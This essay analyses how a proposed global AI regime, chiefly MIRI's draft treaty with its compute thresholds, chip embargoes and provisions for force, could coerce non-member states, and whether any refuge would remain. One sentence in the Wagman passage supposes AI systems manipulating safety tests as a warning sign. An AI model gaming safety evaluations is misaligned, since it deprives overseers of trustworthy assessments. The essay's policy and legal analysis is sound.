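# Coercing states outside a global AI regime, and whether any refuge would remain

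## Treaties, outsiders and the proposed global rules on AI

A global AI regime would be a set of international rules on AI development that apply worldwide, with institutions to monitor and enforce them. None exists as of December 2026. Some scientists, campaigners and politicians want one because they fear that humans could soon lose control of AI. A number of them also want it to act against non-member states, meaning states that never joined the founding treaty or have left it, which conflicts with how international law normally works. There is also a risk that a body strong enough to stop every state from building dangerous AI might be strong enough to keep a bad rule or a bad ruler in place for a very long time.

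### How rules reach states that never agreed to them

Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how other treaties work, sets the general rule that a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that is not a party (a "third State") without that state's consent. Under Article 35, the state must accept any duty expressly and in writing. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a scholarly commentary on the corresponding article in a later convention on international organisations, treats consent as a fundamental principle of international law. The commentary says the UN lawyers who drafted the article barely debated the principle and argued mostly over its consequences and exceptions.

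If sixty states agreed to ban the largest AI projects, a state outside the agreement could still start one without breaking any commitment it had made. The sixty could use some existing law to respond.

One way a treaty rule could bind states that never signed the treaty is by becoming customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, reprinted in *Session 11 VCLT Articles 39. and 40*, does not rule this out. A state that objected consistently while the custom was forming can usually claim an exemption. All other states are bound, and on the standard view they cannot withdraw from custom as they often can from a treaty. This cannot currently happen for AI, because custom depends on what states actually do and the leading AI states are not restraining their AI development.

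The UN Security Council can act much faster. It can declare a situation a threat to international peace and order measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, from trade sanctions up to military force. Article 25 of the Charter then obliges every UN member to carry out the decision, whatever other treaties it has or has not signed. States can do this through national laws such as Australia's *Charter of the United Nations Act 1945*, which lets the Governor-General make regulations to put such decisions into effect, so long as the measures do not involve armed force. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, so a country that stayed out of an AI treaty would still be within the Council's reach. However, the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a resolution, so the Council cannot bind any of them against its will. This limit matters because American and Chinese companies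 build most of the world's strongest AI.

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter instructs the organisation to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles, such as settling disputes peacefully, as far as international peace and security require. The duty falls on the UN because non-members have not consented to the Charter. It would not extend to the rules of an AI treaty. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which would ordinarily seem to include what a country lets its own companies build, but the bar does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII. Article 2(6) is more useful as a precedent for global AI rules than as a means of enforcing them. States agreed in 1945 that some dangers justify holding even non-members to common principles, and advocates of worldwide AI rules now make the same argument about AI.

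States can put commercial pressure on an outsider without any of these legal grounds. Article 34 prevents the sixty members from imposing a legal duty on the sixty-first state, but it does not require them to sell that state anything. Unless their trade agreements forbid it, they can cut off supplies and close their markets, leaving the outsider with a legal right to refuse the rules but no practical way to do so. Several of the AI proposals rely on such pressure far more than on custom or the Charter.

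### Why AI proposals aim at everyone

Many treaties can work without a few states, but a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, supposedly cannot. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no technical solution in sight would let people stay in control of ASI, and fears that one exempt developer would be enough to cause disaster. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. Under the proposed treaty, members would forbid ASI at home and respond to any outsider's attempt to build it with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

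Other writers want the big powers inside because the United States or China would lose ground if its companies slowed down and the other's did not. Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for each side only if it has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research by itself or making more skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests. When the signs appeared, both would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states.

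A deal between two powers could address a race between them, and Peru could stay out without upsetting it. But if a single ASI built anywhere could kill everyone, even the smallest country would have to be included. The case for coercing every outsider therefore depends on something like this premise, which is Miotti's, because fear of falling behind China would not justify going that far.

Reaching everyone would be hopeless if people could build ASI in a garage. What prevents that today is the sheer quantity of calculation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. A common rule of thumb is

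training compute ≈ 6 × (adjustable values in the model) × (word fragments it trains on).

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty based on the amount of compute used to train a model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text, for example, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this measure because they can estimate it before the model exists, from the number of chips and the hours they will run. Above a set amount of compute, developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause projects with unacceptable risks. A summary of the same work, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, adds that the treaty would need both the United States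 and China as parties to be effective.

Computation on this scale requires specialised chips that very few firms can make. Miotti reports that TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced AI chips. The lithography machines it needs, which print circuits onto silicon, come from a single Dutch company, ASML. The American firm NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips. A coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States could deny a newcomer this hardware without using military force. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they draw as much power as a small city. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

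This control is incomplete. Cutting off new chips doesn't affect the chips a state already owns, and a satellite photograph can show a building but not what is running inside it. The control also may not last. Miotti expects algorithms to improve and hardware to shrink, and thinks that within a few years ASI might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. Miotti concludes that governments must act quickly. But if they do establish the regime, it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of computers in more and more places to keep its reach, so powers that looked modest at the founding would have to grow.

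### Where things stand in late 2026

Current international arrangements on AI consist of advice, discussion and pledges, and none gives anyone the power to make an unwilling state stop its AI work. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, says that in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI risks and a "Global Dialogue" for states to discuss AI rules, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies signed a declaration in Paris, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

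Several governments want to go a little further. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The institution does not exist yet, and the text does not mention penalties or states that decline to take part. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. Of the three governments at chokepoints in the chip supply chain, only the Dutch government signed.

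The next day, at the opening of the General Assembly's annual debate, President Trump said that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as reported in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had called that morning for a multilateral framework to manage AI risk, and President Lula of Brazil had called for regulation of AI and the big technology companies. According to 정, President Macron of France instead proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model together, so that none of them becomes a vassal of the great powers. A strict worldwide ban might one day have to stop such a project.

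The heads of the American companies disagreed with their president about oversight. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasted the speech with the trip that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were making to the UN to ask for oversight. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of the AI company Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. According to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, all well short of a ban. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, thought such requests too soft and wanted countries to close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements.

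China's position is more open, at least officially. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, in which it holds a veto. China was also the first major power to propose a dedicated world institution for AI, in July 2025, according to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The post recommends a treaty organisation that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

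Outright prohibition has a surprisingly broad following. Miotti counts among its supporters Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, who both joined a call for it in the autumn of 2025. Miotti argued for prohibition again in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). On the same day, Sanders and Casar, two progressive members of the US Congress, unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), with up to 20 years in prison for violations. The bill would also commit the United States to preventing ASI "anywhere in the world" through agreements, work with allies and tools such as export controls. Its definition of ASI includes systems that merely match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks,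 a much lower bar than the usual one. The scope of any ban depends on such a definition, which lawmakers could get wrong. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats the AI companies' own warnings as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Existing draft texts include *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative treaty to keep anyone from building ASI, and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, that provides for action against non-members.

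Trump restated the American refusal on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), in Hürriyet Daily News, has "globalist" in place of "robust". Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strict rules of any kind, while opposing "globalist" regulation would rule out only international ones. Either way, the United States is not about to join a global AI regime.

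But the United States is willing to act alone to restrict AI in other countries. Days before the speech, Business Standard reports, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a US licence for advanced American chips for customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep China from using computing power offshore. None of the five countries had a vote on the rule. Earlier in the year, according to Miotti, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to switch both off. A single state therefore already sets rules for some of what outsiders can do with AI, without their agreement.

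A treaty with the same kind of reach looks distant but might arrive suddenly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Negotiators would then have little time to check the founding text for errors. Guterres is also leaving office at what *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls a critical moment for AI governance, so a new Secretary-General may have to handle it.

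Mistakes in ordinary treaties are survivable partly because a state that regrets joining can often leave and do things differently. Leaving is pointless if the rules are enforced against non-members too. If the rules turn out to be wrong, or the wrong people gain control of the institution, it is unclear what could still correct an enforcer whose reach extends to everyone. Whether states may rightly impose rules on others without their consent is a separate dispute.

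## What it means to coerce a state that never joined

A coalition formed to prevent ASI could refuse to sell Peru any AI chips, freeze the money Peru keeps abroad, or bomb a data centre outside Lima. Each step would make it harder for Peru to build ASI, and Peru would have agreed to none of them. The bombing is plainly coercion, but it is less clear whether the refusal to sell is. That question matters because the AI proposals rely so heavily on refusing to sell.

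### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his analysis as follows. P coerces Q into not doing A if P wants to stop Q from doing A, P credibly announces a consequence that would make doing A worse for Q than not doing it, and Q then refrains at least partly to avoid that consequence. Suppose the coalition warns Peru that it will freeze Peru's foreign assets unless Peru closes a data centre. If Peru believes the warning and closes the data centre because of it, the coalition has coerced Peru.

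But an ordinary sale also attaches an unwelcome consequence to a choice, since a customer who doesn't pay the travel agent gets no holiday. The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with a baseline, which is how the recipient would fare without it. Refusing a threat leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, and refusing an offer does not. If Peru keeps its data centre open, it loses money it would otherwise have had, so the coalition has made a threat. If the coalition promises Peru chips on condition that it joins, and Peru has never had such chips, refusing leaves Peru where it was, so the promise looks like an offer.

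Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events, which can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Kiener's *Coercion* retells Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 starts demanding an unpleasant task as well. Morally the dealer should not be selling the drug at all, yet Nozick counts the demand as a threat because the addict expected the usual sale.

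Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), still a standard starting point, defines coercion in moral terms. On Wertheimer's test, a proposal is coercive if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right, and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This test suits a court deciding whether a signed contract is valid, but it suits AI enforcement badly because the two sides would disagree about exactly what an outsider has a right to build. The coalition could describe a strike on a data centre as rightful self-defence and so deny that it was coercion. With a definition that has no moral terms, both sides can describe the strike in the same words and argue separately about whether it was justified. Kiener reports a similar argument from philosophers who reject moralised definitions. They argue that a police officer who orders someone at gunpoint to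 drop a weapon is coercing that person, just as a robber would be.

Nozick's account needs two other changes before it fits states. It covers only threats, so it leaves out a coalition that destroys a data centre without warning, giving the owner nothing to decide. Kiener calls this physical coercion, as opposed to volitional coercion, which works through the victim's choice. Nozick also required the coercion to succeed. On that view, sanctions that a government defied for twenty years would not be coercion, even if they had impoverished the country. Others, such as Grant Lamond, drop this requirement and treat coercion as a technique that may fail.

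Coercing a state means threatening or imposing a loss, measured against a stated baseline, to make the state do what it has not agreed to do.

### When a refusal to sell is coercion

Suppose a coalition controls every factory that can make advanced AI chips and refuses to sell the chips to Peru. If Peru has never bought any, it is no worse off than it was last year, and the coalition seems only to be withholding a benefit. The same is true under Wertheimer's test, unless Peru has some right to buy chips.

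If Peru had been buying chips for years, the cut-off would take away something it expected to have, and Nozick's example of the dealer suggests that this is a threat. Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, would not have accepted past custom as enough to make it one. In Frankfurt's example, from the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but has only made them a worse offer.

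David Zimmerman's baseline is more useful here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his case of a destitute person on an island who is offered work for very low pay. The job is better than starving, so it seems to be an offer. But if the employer has been stopping the islander from building a boat, Zimmerman compares the job with what the islander could have found on the mainland and concludes that the offer is coercive. A coalition would be doing what the employer did if it stopped Peru both from building its own chip factory and from buying from a supplier outside the coalition.

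If the coalition's governments agree to forbid chip companies from selling to Peru, Peru loses purchases it could have made if the coalition had never formed. One could reply that the coalition is only withholding goods, since a lithography machine belongs to ASML, and that Peru would be unlucky rather than coerced if every owner of such machines independently decided not to deal with it. But chip companies generally want customers, and they would turn Peru away because of their governments' agreement.

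This suggests measuring every case against a baseline of what the outsider would have had without the coalition's joint action, including its own property and territory and the freedom to buy from any willing seller. By that measure, a single state that keeps its own products at home withholds a benefit, while a coalition that stops willing sellers, or prevents the outsider from making chips itself, imposes a loss. The coalition is coercing the outsider if it does this to make that state join or give up a project.

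On Joel Feinberg's rival account, as Kiener explains it, an offer can coerce if refusing it means an unacceptable consequence, even when whoever makes the offer did nothing to cause the predicament. Going without AI chips may be tolerable for a country whose hospitals and banks don't yet depend on them. Twenty years later, the same country might find the pressure almost irresistible, even though the coalition had not changed its policy. Feinberg's account shows how the pressure could grow, but it is a poor definition of coercion between states, because it would let a seller coerce a buyer merely by having something the buyer badly needs.

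The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* notes that a gap in wealth between two countries does not by itself make their dealings coercive. Sometimes the coercion lies in the force or control behind the trade, which in a chip embargo means the rules that punish a company for selling.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public text for such a coalition. Scher and colleagues wrote it at MIRI to illustrate what governments could agree to, with the United States and China in the lead, and they call its numbers best guesses.

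Members would have to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit would be 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. These limits are low. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit for a new model, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used about three times the limit.

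A separate limit applies to hardware. Any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so reaching the level at which monitoring starts would take

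10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

The banned level is a hundred times higher, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could train a modest model in secret but would need about two years to train a forbidden one.

These numbers would not stay adequate for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. A later analysis on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog suggests the factor might be as high as sixty a year for developers catching up with existing models, which would shorten the four years to about fourteen months. The coalition's technical body could lower the thresholds in response, and outsiders would have no say.

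The figures have not changed since November 2025. A 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 both keep the two main thresholds and the 16-chip limit. The team's blog listed no newer draft as of September 2026.

The limits formally bind only members, as Article 34 of the Vienna Convention would require. But Article II of the draft presumes that any AI development beyond the training limits and without the technical body's authorisation aims at ASI, and Article XII permits force against non-members that pursue ASI. If Peru trained a large medical model, it could be presumed to be pursuing ASI and face the use of force. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology, but the coalition's technical body grants them, so Peru would need permission from an organisation it had never joined.

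### What members could do to an outsider

Article I requires each member to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent ASI development in non-member states. MIRI's summary stresses that members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but they could not protect an outsider from members that did. This goes further than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose first article only forbids helping others get nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues justify the stronger wording on the premise that even one ASI, built anywhere, would be too many.

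Articles V to VII would keep chips from the outsider. Article V would move members' large clusters into monitored facilities, leaving few chips elsewhere to smuggle. Under Article VI, members would presume against any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. They would also need the technical body's authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. This category includes the processors in most phones and laptops, so the restriction could affect even a country with no interest in AI research.

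An outsider could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, at least at first. Under Article VII the coalition would check what those chips were doing, and it could install mechanisms to switch them off remotely. Scher and colleagues add that members could later ban non-members from renting computing power, and even from using AI models over the internet. Meanwhile the chips the outsider already owned would wear out.

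Article VIII would bar members from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing forbidden research, or supplying chips for it. Forbidden research includes work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. This mostly withholds a benefit from the outside state, which could still do the research with its own people and money.

In a post of 25 November 2025, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a few leading researchers could greatly strengthen an outsider's programme if they moved there. The team therefore thinks researchers who cross the coalition's red lines should know that they risk arrest, even if they have moved to a non-member state. The draft's articles contain no power to arrest people abroad. Article IX requires each member to penalise forbidden research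 at home, and a footnote suggests that governments might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build ASI.

The post doesn't specify where the arrest would happen. A member could detain its own citizen at an airport on the way home without entering the outsider's territory, but to reach someone who stayed in Lima, it would need Peru's cooperation or agents willing to operate there without it. The team would also use gentler methods, such as paying former AI developers to do safer work, which would make it more expensive for an outsider to hire them.

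States outside the coalition could cause trouble without coming close to ASI themselves. Companies in member states might secretly move research to them, and their own firms, free of safety costs, might undercut competitors. To draw these states in, the team proposes offering access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical assistance and help with costs. States that still refused would face bans on importing their AI services, restrictions on raw materials for AI hardware, and sabotage of prohibited research.

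Article X says members are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member countries, using satellites, intercepted communications and cyber operations. Members could also resolve suspicions about each other through inspections at 24 hours' notice, but outsiders have not agreed to admit inspectors. The coalition would therefore tend to have the weakest evidence about the states that cooperated least. An outsider could reduce its risk of being bombed under the agreement by inviting inspectors in, but it would then be accepting part of that agreement.

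Article XII provides for the use of force. Its first paragraph calls ASI development anywhere a threat to every member, and invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify pre-emptive action. This stretches the Charter, since Article 51 refers to an armed attack and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense. The second paragraph lets a member act on "credible evidence" that any state, member or not, is pursuing ASI or is about to. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, but members may skip them in an emergency.

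The third paragraph lists the Protective Actions, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action to stop the development of ASI. They include cyber attacks on AI projects, the seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on hardware and facilities. Under the fourth paragraph, members must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements." Later paragraphs add limits and a review after each action, but a single member could still strike first on its own reading of the evidence.

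MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accept that coercion could end in war. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that saving humanity could justify limited military action, or even a war if the defiant state chose to escalate. It also argues that few governments would need coercing, because a government that understood the danger would be afraid, for its own sake, to build ASI. That may be right about governments that share MIRI's view of the risk, but the enforcement powers are for those that don't.

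The threat of force would be more credible than many military threats. Carrying out a threat is often pointless once the other side has defied it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement gives massive nuclear retaliation as the standard example. But bombing a data centre before it finishes training an ASI could still prevent the ASI from being completed. A strike on Peru would carry little military risk for the United States, while a strike on Russia could start a nuclear war. So although Article XII treats all outsiders alike on paper, in practice it would constrain the weak ones much more.

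### How much independence each measure removes

A state is independent to the extent that it can make and carry out decisions about its own territory without anyone's permission. By that measure, the powers in the draft and the post rank roughly as follows, from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | Where it appears | What the outsider loses | Is it coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with research | Article VIII | Foreign expertise | Usually not |
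| Spying | Article X | Secrecy | Not by itself |
| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | Article XII(2) | Trade, money and travel | Yes |
| Blocking chips and chip-making equipment | Articles V to VII | Control over its own computing | Yes, if others would have sold them |
| Arresting researchers on its territory | The post, on a broad reading | The power to protect residents | Yes |
| Sabotage | Article XII(3) | The project | Yes |
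| Seizure and strikes | Article XII(3) | The project, the hardware and perhaps lives | Yes |

Sanctions rank below the chip embargo because a determined government can choose to endure them, as North Korea did when it built nuclear weapons, whereas enduring an embargo does not give it advanced chips. Sabotage and strikes rank highest because they leave the government no choice, however much hardship it is willing to accept.

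Over a long period, however, an embargo could be more coercive than a strike. A strike destroys one facility, and a state that can still buy chips may rebuild it within a few years. A complete fifty-year embargo would take a whole field of policy out of the outsider's control without any use of force. Under such an embargo, Peru could not train its own medical or military models, or run an AI service that a foreign government disliked.

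The measures also reinforce one another. The obvious way for a state to escape the embargo is to build its own chip industry, which would be very difficult but perhaps not impossible over several decades. But Article XII allows Protective Actions against ASI projects that break the draft's rules on chip production, so an unmonitored factory could become a target if the coalition believed it was meant for ASI. The coalition would then be using force to maintain the embargo, much as the employer in Zimmerman's example guarded the beach.

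### Sabotage without a common authority

States can use force against AI projects without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that if a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would fear both that it would succeed and that it would lose control of the system. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference, then, if necessary, through open cyber attacks and strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

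The three think this already roughly describes the position of the AI superpowers. They recommend making it more stable, for example by clarifying the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities. Judging by the title of an April 2025 blog post, the MIRI team thought the scheme needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Under MAIM, several states could each enforce their own limits, and no organisation would define a forbidden training run for everyone. The United States might tolerate a project that China would sabotage. States could keep developing AI as long as their rivals did not feel too threatened. The MIRI draft would in practice apply a single set of thresholds to every country, even though individual members could carry out the strikes.

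Under MAIM, a state that sabotaged a rival would have to expect sabotage in return, which gives it a reason to be careful. Members of the MIRI coalition, by contrast, promise not to treat one another's proper Protective Actions as provocations or retaliate for them. This lowers the risk of a wider war, but it also removes one thing that might stop a member from striking on poor evidence.

The great powers would therefore keep more of their independence under MAIM, because they could threaten one another. A small state could not, and it would have to avoid alarming any power able to reach it. If each of three powers had an independent 70 percent chance of leaving a Peruvian project alone, all three would do so only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Having several enforcers and no common authority might only give Peru more governments to satisfy.

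## What a refuge is and when the last one is gone

In the third chapter of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), Edward Gibbon gives two reasons why tyranny was harder to bear in Rome than elsewhere. The victims still had some idea of their ancestors' freedom, and they had nowhere to run. In the Europe of Gibbon's day, a tyrant's enemy could cross a nearby border and find safety, a new career, freedom to complain and perhaps a chance of revenge. Rome ruled so much of the known world that a bad emperor turned it into "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies."

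The foreign land beyond Rome's frontier was little use to a fugitive. Gibbon mentions deserts, hostile tribes, and dependent kings who would gladly hand a fugitive back to win the emperor's favour. In a footnote, he describes a knight who tried to flee to the Parthians, Rome's rivals in the east, under the emperor Tiberius. The knight got no farther than the straits of Sicily, and Tiberius saw so little danger in his example that he didn't bother to punish him. A refuge therefore has to be somewhere people can reach, with rulers who are willing and able to keep them.

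Ilya Somin, an American legal scholar, makes a modern version of the argument in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Somin thinks that "voting with your feet", or moving to a place with better government, works better than voting at the ballot box. A single ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. Migrants choose the government they will live under, so they have a reason to learn about it first. A world government would end this choice, because everyone would live under it wherever they went. Voters might still be able to remove its leaders, but Somin sees no guarantee that it would be democratic or stay so. Somin concedes that a world government might open the borders between today's countries, which would let people choose among regional governments more freely than they can now.

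An AI regime like the one in the MIRI draft would be much narrower than a world government. It would not run schools or set income taxes, and a dissident might be safe in a country that could not buy chips. Whether any refuge remained would depend on what people wanted it for.

### Four functions

A refuge is a jurisdiction outside the regime's reach that can shelter people, allow a forbidden activity, offer a comparison with the regime or hold enough power to act as a counterweight to it. Gibbon describes all four functions in a few lines about Europe. The fugitive finds safety and can complain openly, which would have been dangerous at home, while the tyrant has to consider the example of other rulers and has enemies to fear.

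Shelter means admitting people the regime wants and refusing to give them up. Article X of the MIRI draft would itself create some shelter by requiring members to offer asylum to whistleblowers who report forbidden AI projects, and to their families. An engineer could therefore escape from a secret project in an outside state. But the MIRI team wants engineers to risk arrest, even abroad, if they leave a member state to continue forbidden research.

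People who take a forbidden activity to another country need equipment there as well as legal permission. A writer who cannot publish at home needs little more than a printer abroad, but an AI developer also needs chips, so an embargo can prevent AI development even where it is legal.

People can compare their government with another without moving, as long as news reaches them. Gibbon tells of a Persian nobleman who never left the sultan's presence without checking that his head was still on his shoulders. He apparently slept well anyway, because he knew of no government except absolute monarchy. The Romans suffered more because they knew of a better government from their own history. History would be less help to people living under a ban on ASI, because it would contain no example of an ASI that people had built safely. Evidence that the ban was too strict would have to come from new research,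 some of which might be possible only outside the regime.

Countervailing power is the ability to seriously harm the regime if it attacks, or to help others resist it. Somin argues that rival free societies have been the greatest threat to totalitarian governments, either by overthrowing them, as with Nazi Germany, or by setting an example that encouraged revolt and reform, as in the Soviet bloc. Power also protects the other functions, because a country that cannot defend itself can shelter fugitives only for as long as the regime tolerates it, unless a stronger country stands behind it.

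### Four imagined states

Suppose a coalition enforces MIRI's limits across the world, and four states remain outside it.

One kind of refuge has no advanced chips but is free in everything else. It can take in dissidents, persecuted minorities and anyone else who does not care about AI. It can experiment with taxes, schools and medicine, and other countries can learn from the results. It can show what life is like with very little AI, but it cannot show whether the coalition's training limits are too strict, because it has no means of exceeding them. Its power depends on its army and economy. Many countries are already partly in this position. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, describes a "Compute South" of countries that must rent advanced chips from a "Compute North" that has priority access to them. A country that rents chips can use AI, but another government can change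 the terms.

Another state has plenty of chips, but foreign inspectors watch them. Scher and colleagues suggest something like this for Taiwan, whose disputed status would make membership awkward. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites through an agreement that also involves the United States. Countries can accept this kind of inspection and still largely run their own affairs, as those hosting the agency's more than 1,400 surveillance cameras do.

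The AI inspectors would have more say, however. Under the draft, a medium-sized training run would need advance written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse. The chips might also carry off-switches that the coalition could operate remotely. A state whose banks and hospitals ran on those chips would have reason to hesitate before sheltering someone whom Washington or Beijing wanted back. The draft would not authorise a shutdown for that reason, but the state might still fear one, and would then resemble Gibbon's dependent kings. A state without the chips would be poorer but would not be exposed to a shutdown.

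A third state has chips and no inspectors, but admits no migrants. Its own citizens can do what the coalition forbids, but it cannot shelter outsiders, so the foot voting that Somin values would not work there. Outsiders could still use it as a comparison if its scientists published their results. If the state also censored its scientists, outsiders would learn little beyond what spies and satellites could discover.

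The last state refuses the rules and has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel built them without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea got them after leaving it. A holdout like this could deter an attack on its data centres, though it might run short of new chips. Somin credits deterrence with much of the world's success in avoiding nuclear war since 1945, and warns that a world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could use them on a rebellious city without fearing retaliation. The holdout would prevent such a monopoly, but it might be a terrible place to live, and its example might persuade few people to change anything.

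| Imagined state | Shelter | Forbidden AI work | Comparison | Power to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips, otherwise free | Yes, except perhaps for AI researchers | No | Yes, except on large-scale AI | Weak |
| Chips under foreign inspectors | Yes, but under pressure | No | On permitted uses of AI | Weak |
| Untouched, but closed to migrants | Only for its own citizens | Yes | If news gets out | Depends on its size |
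| Nuclear-armed holdout | Depends on its government | Yes, with the chips it has | Depends on its openness | Strong |

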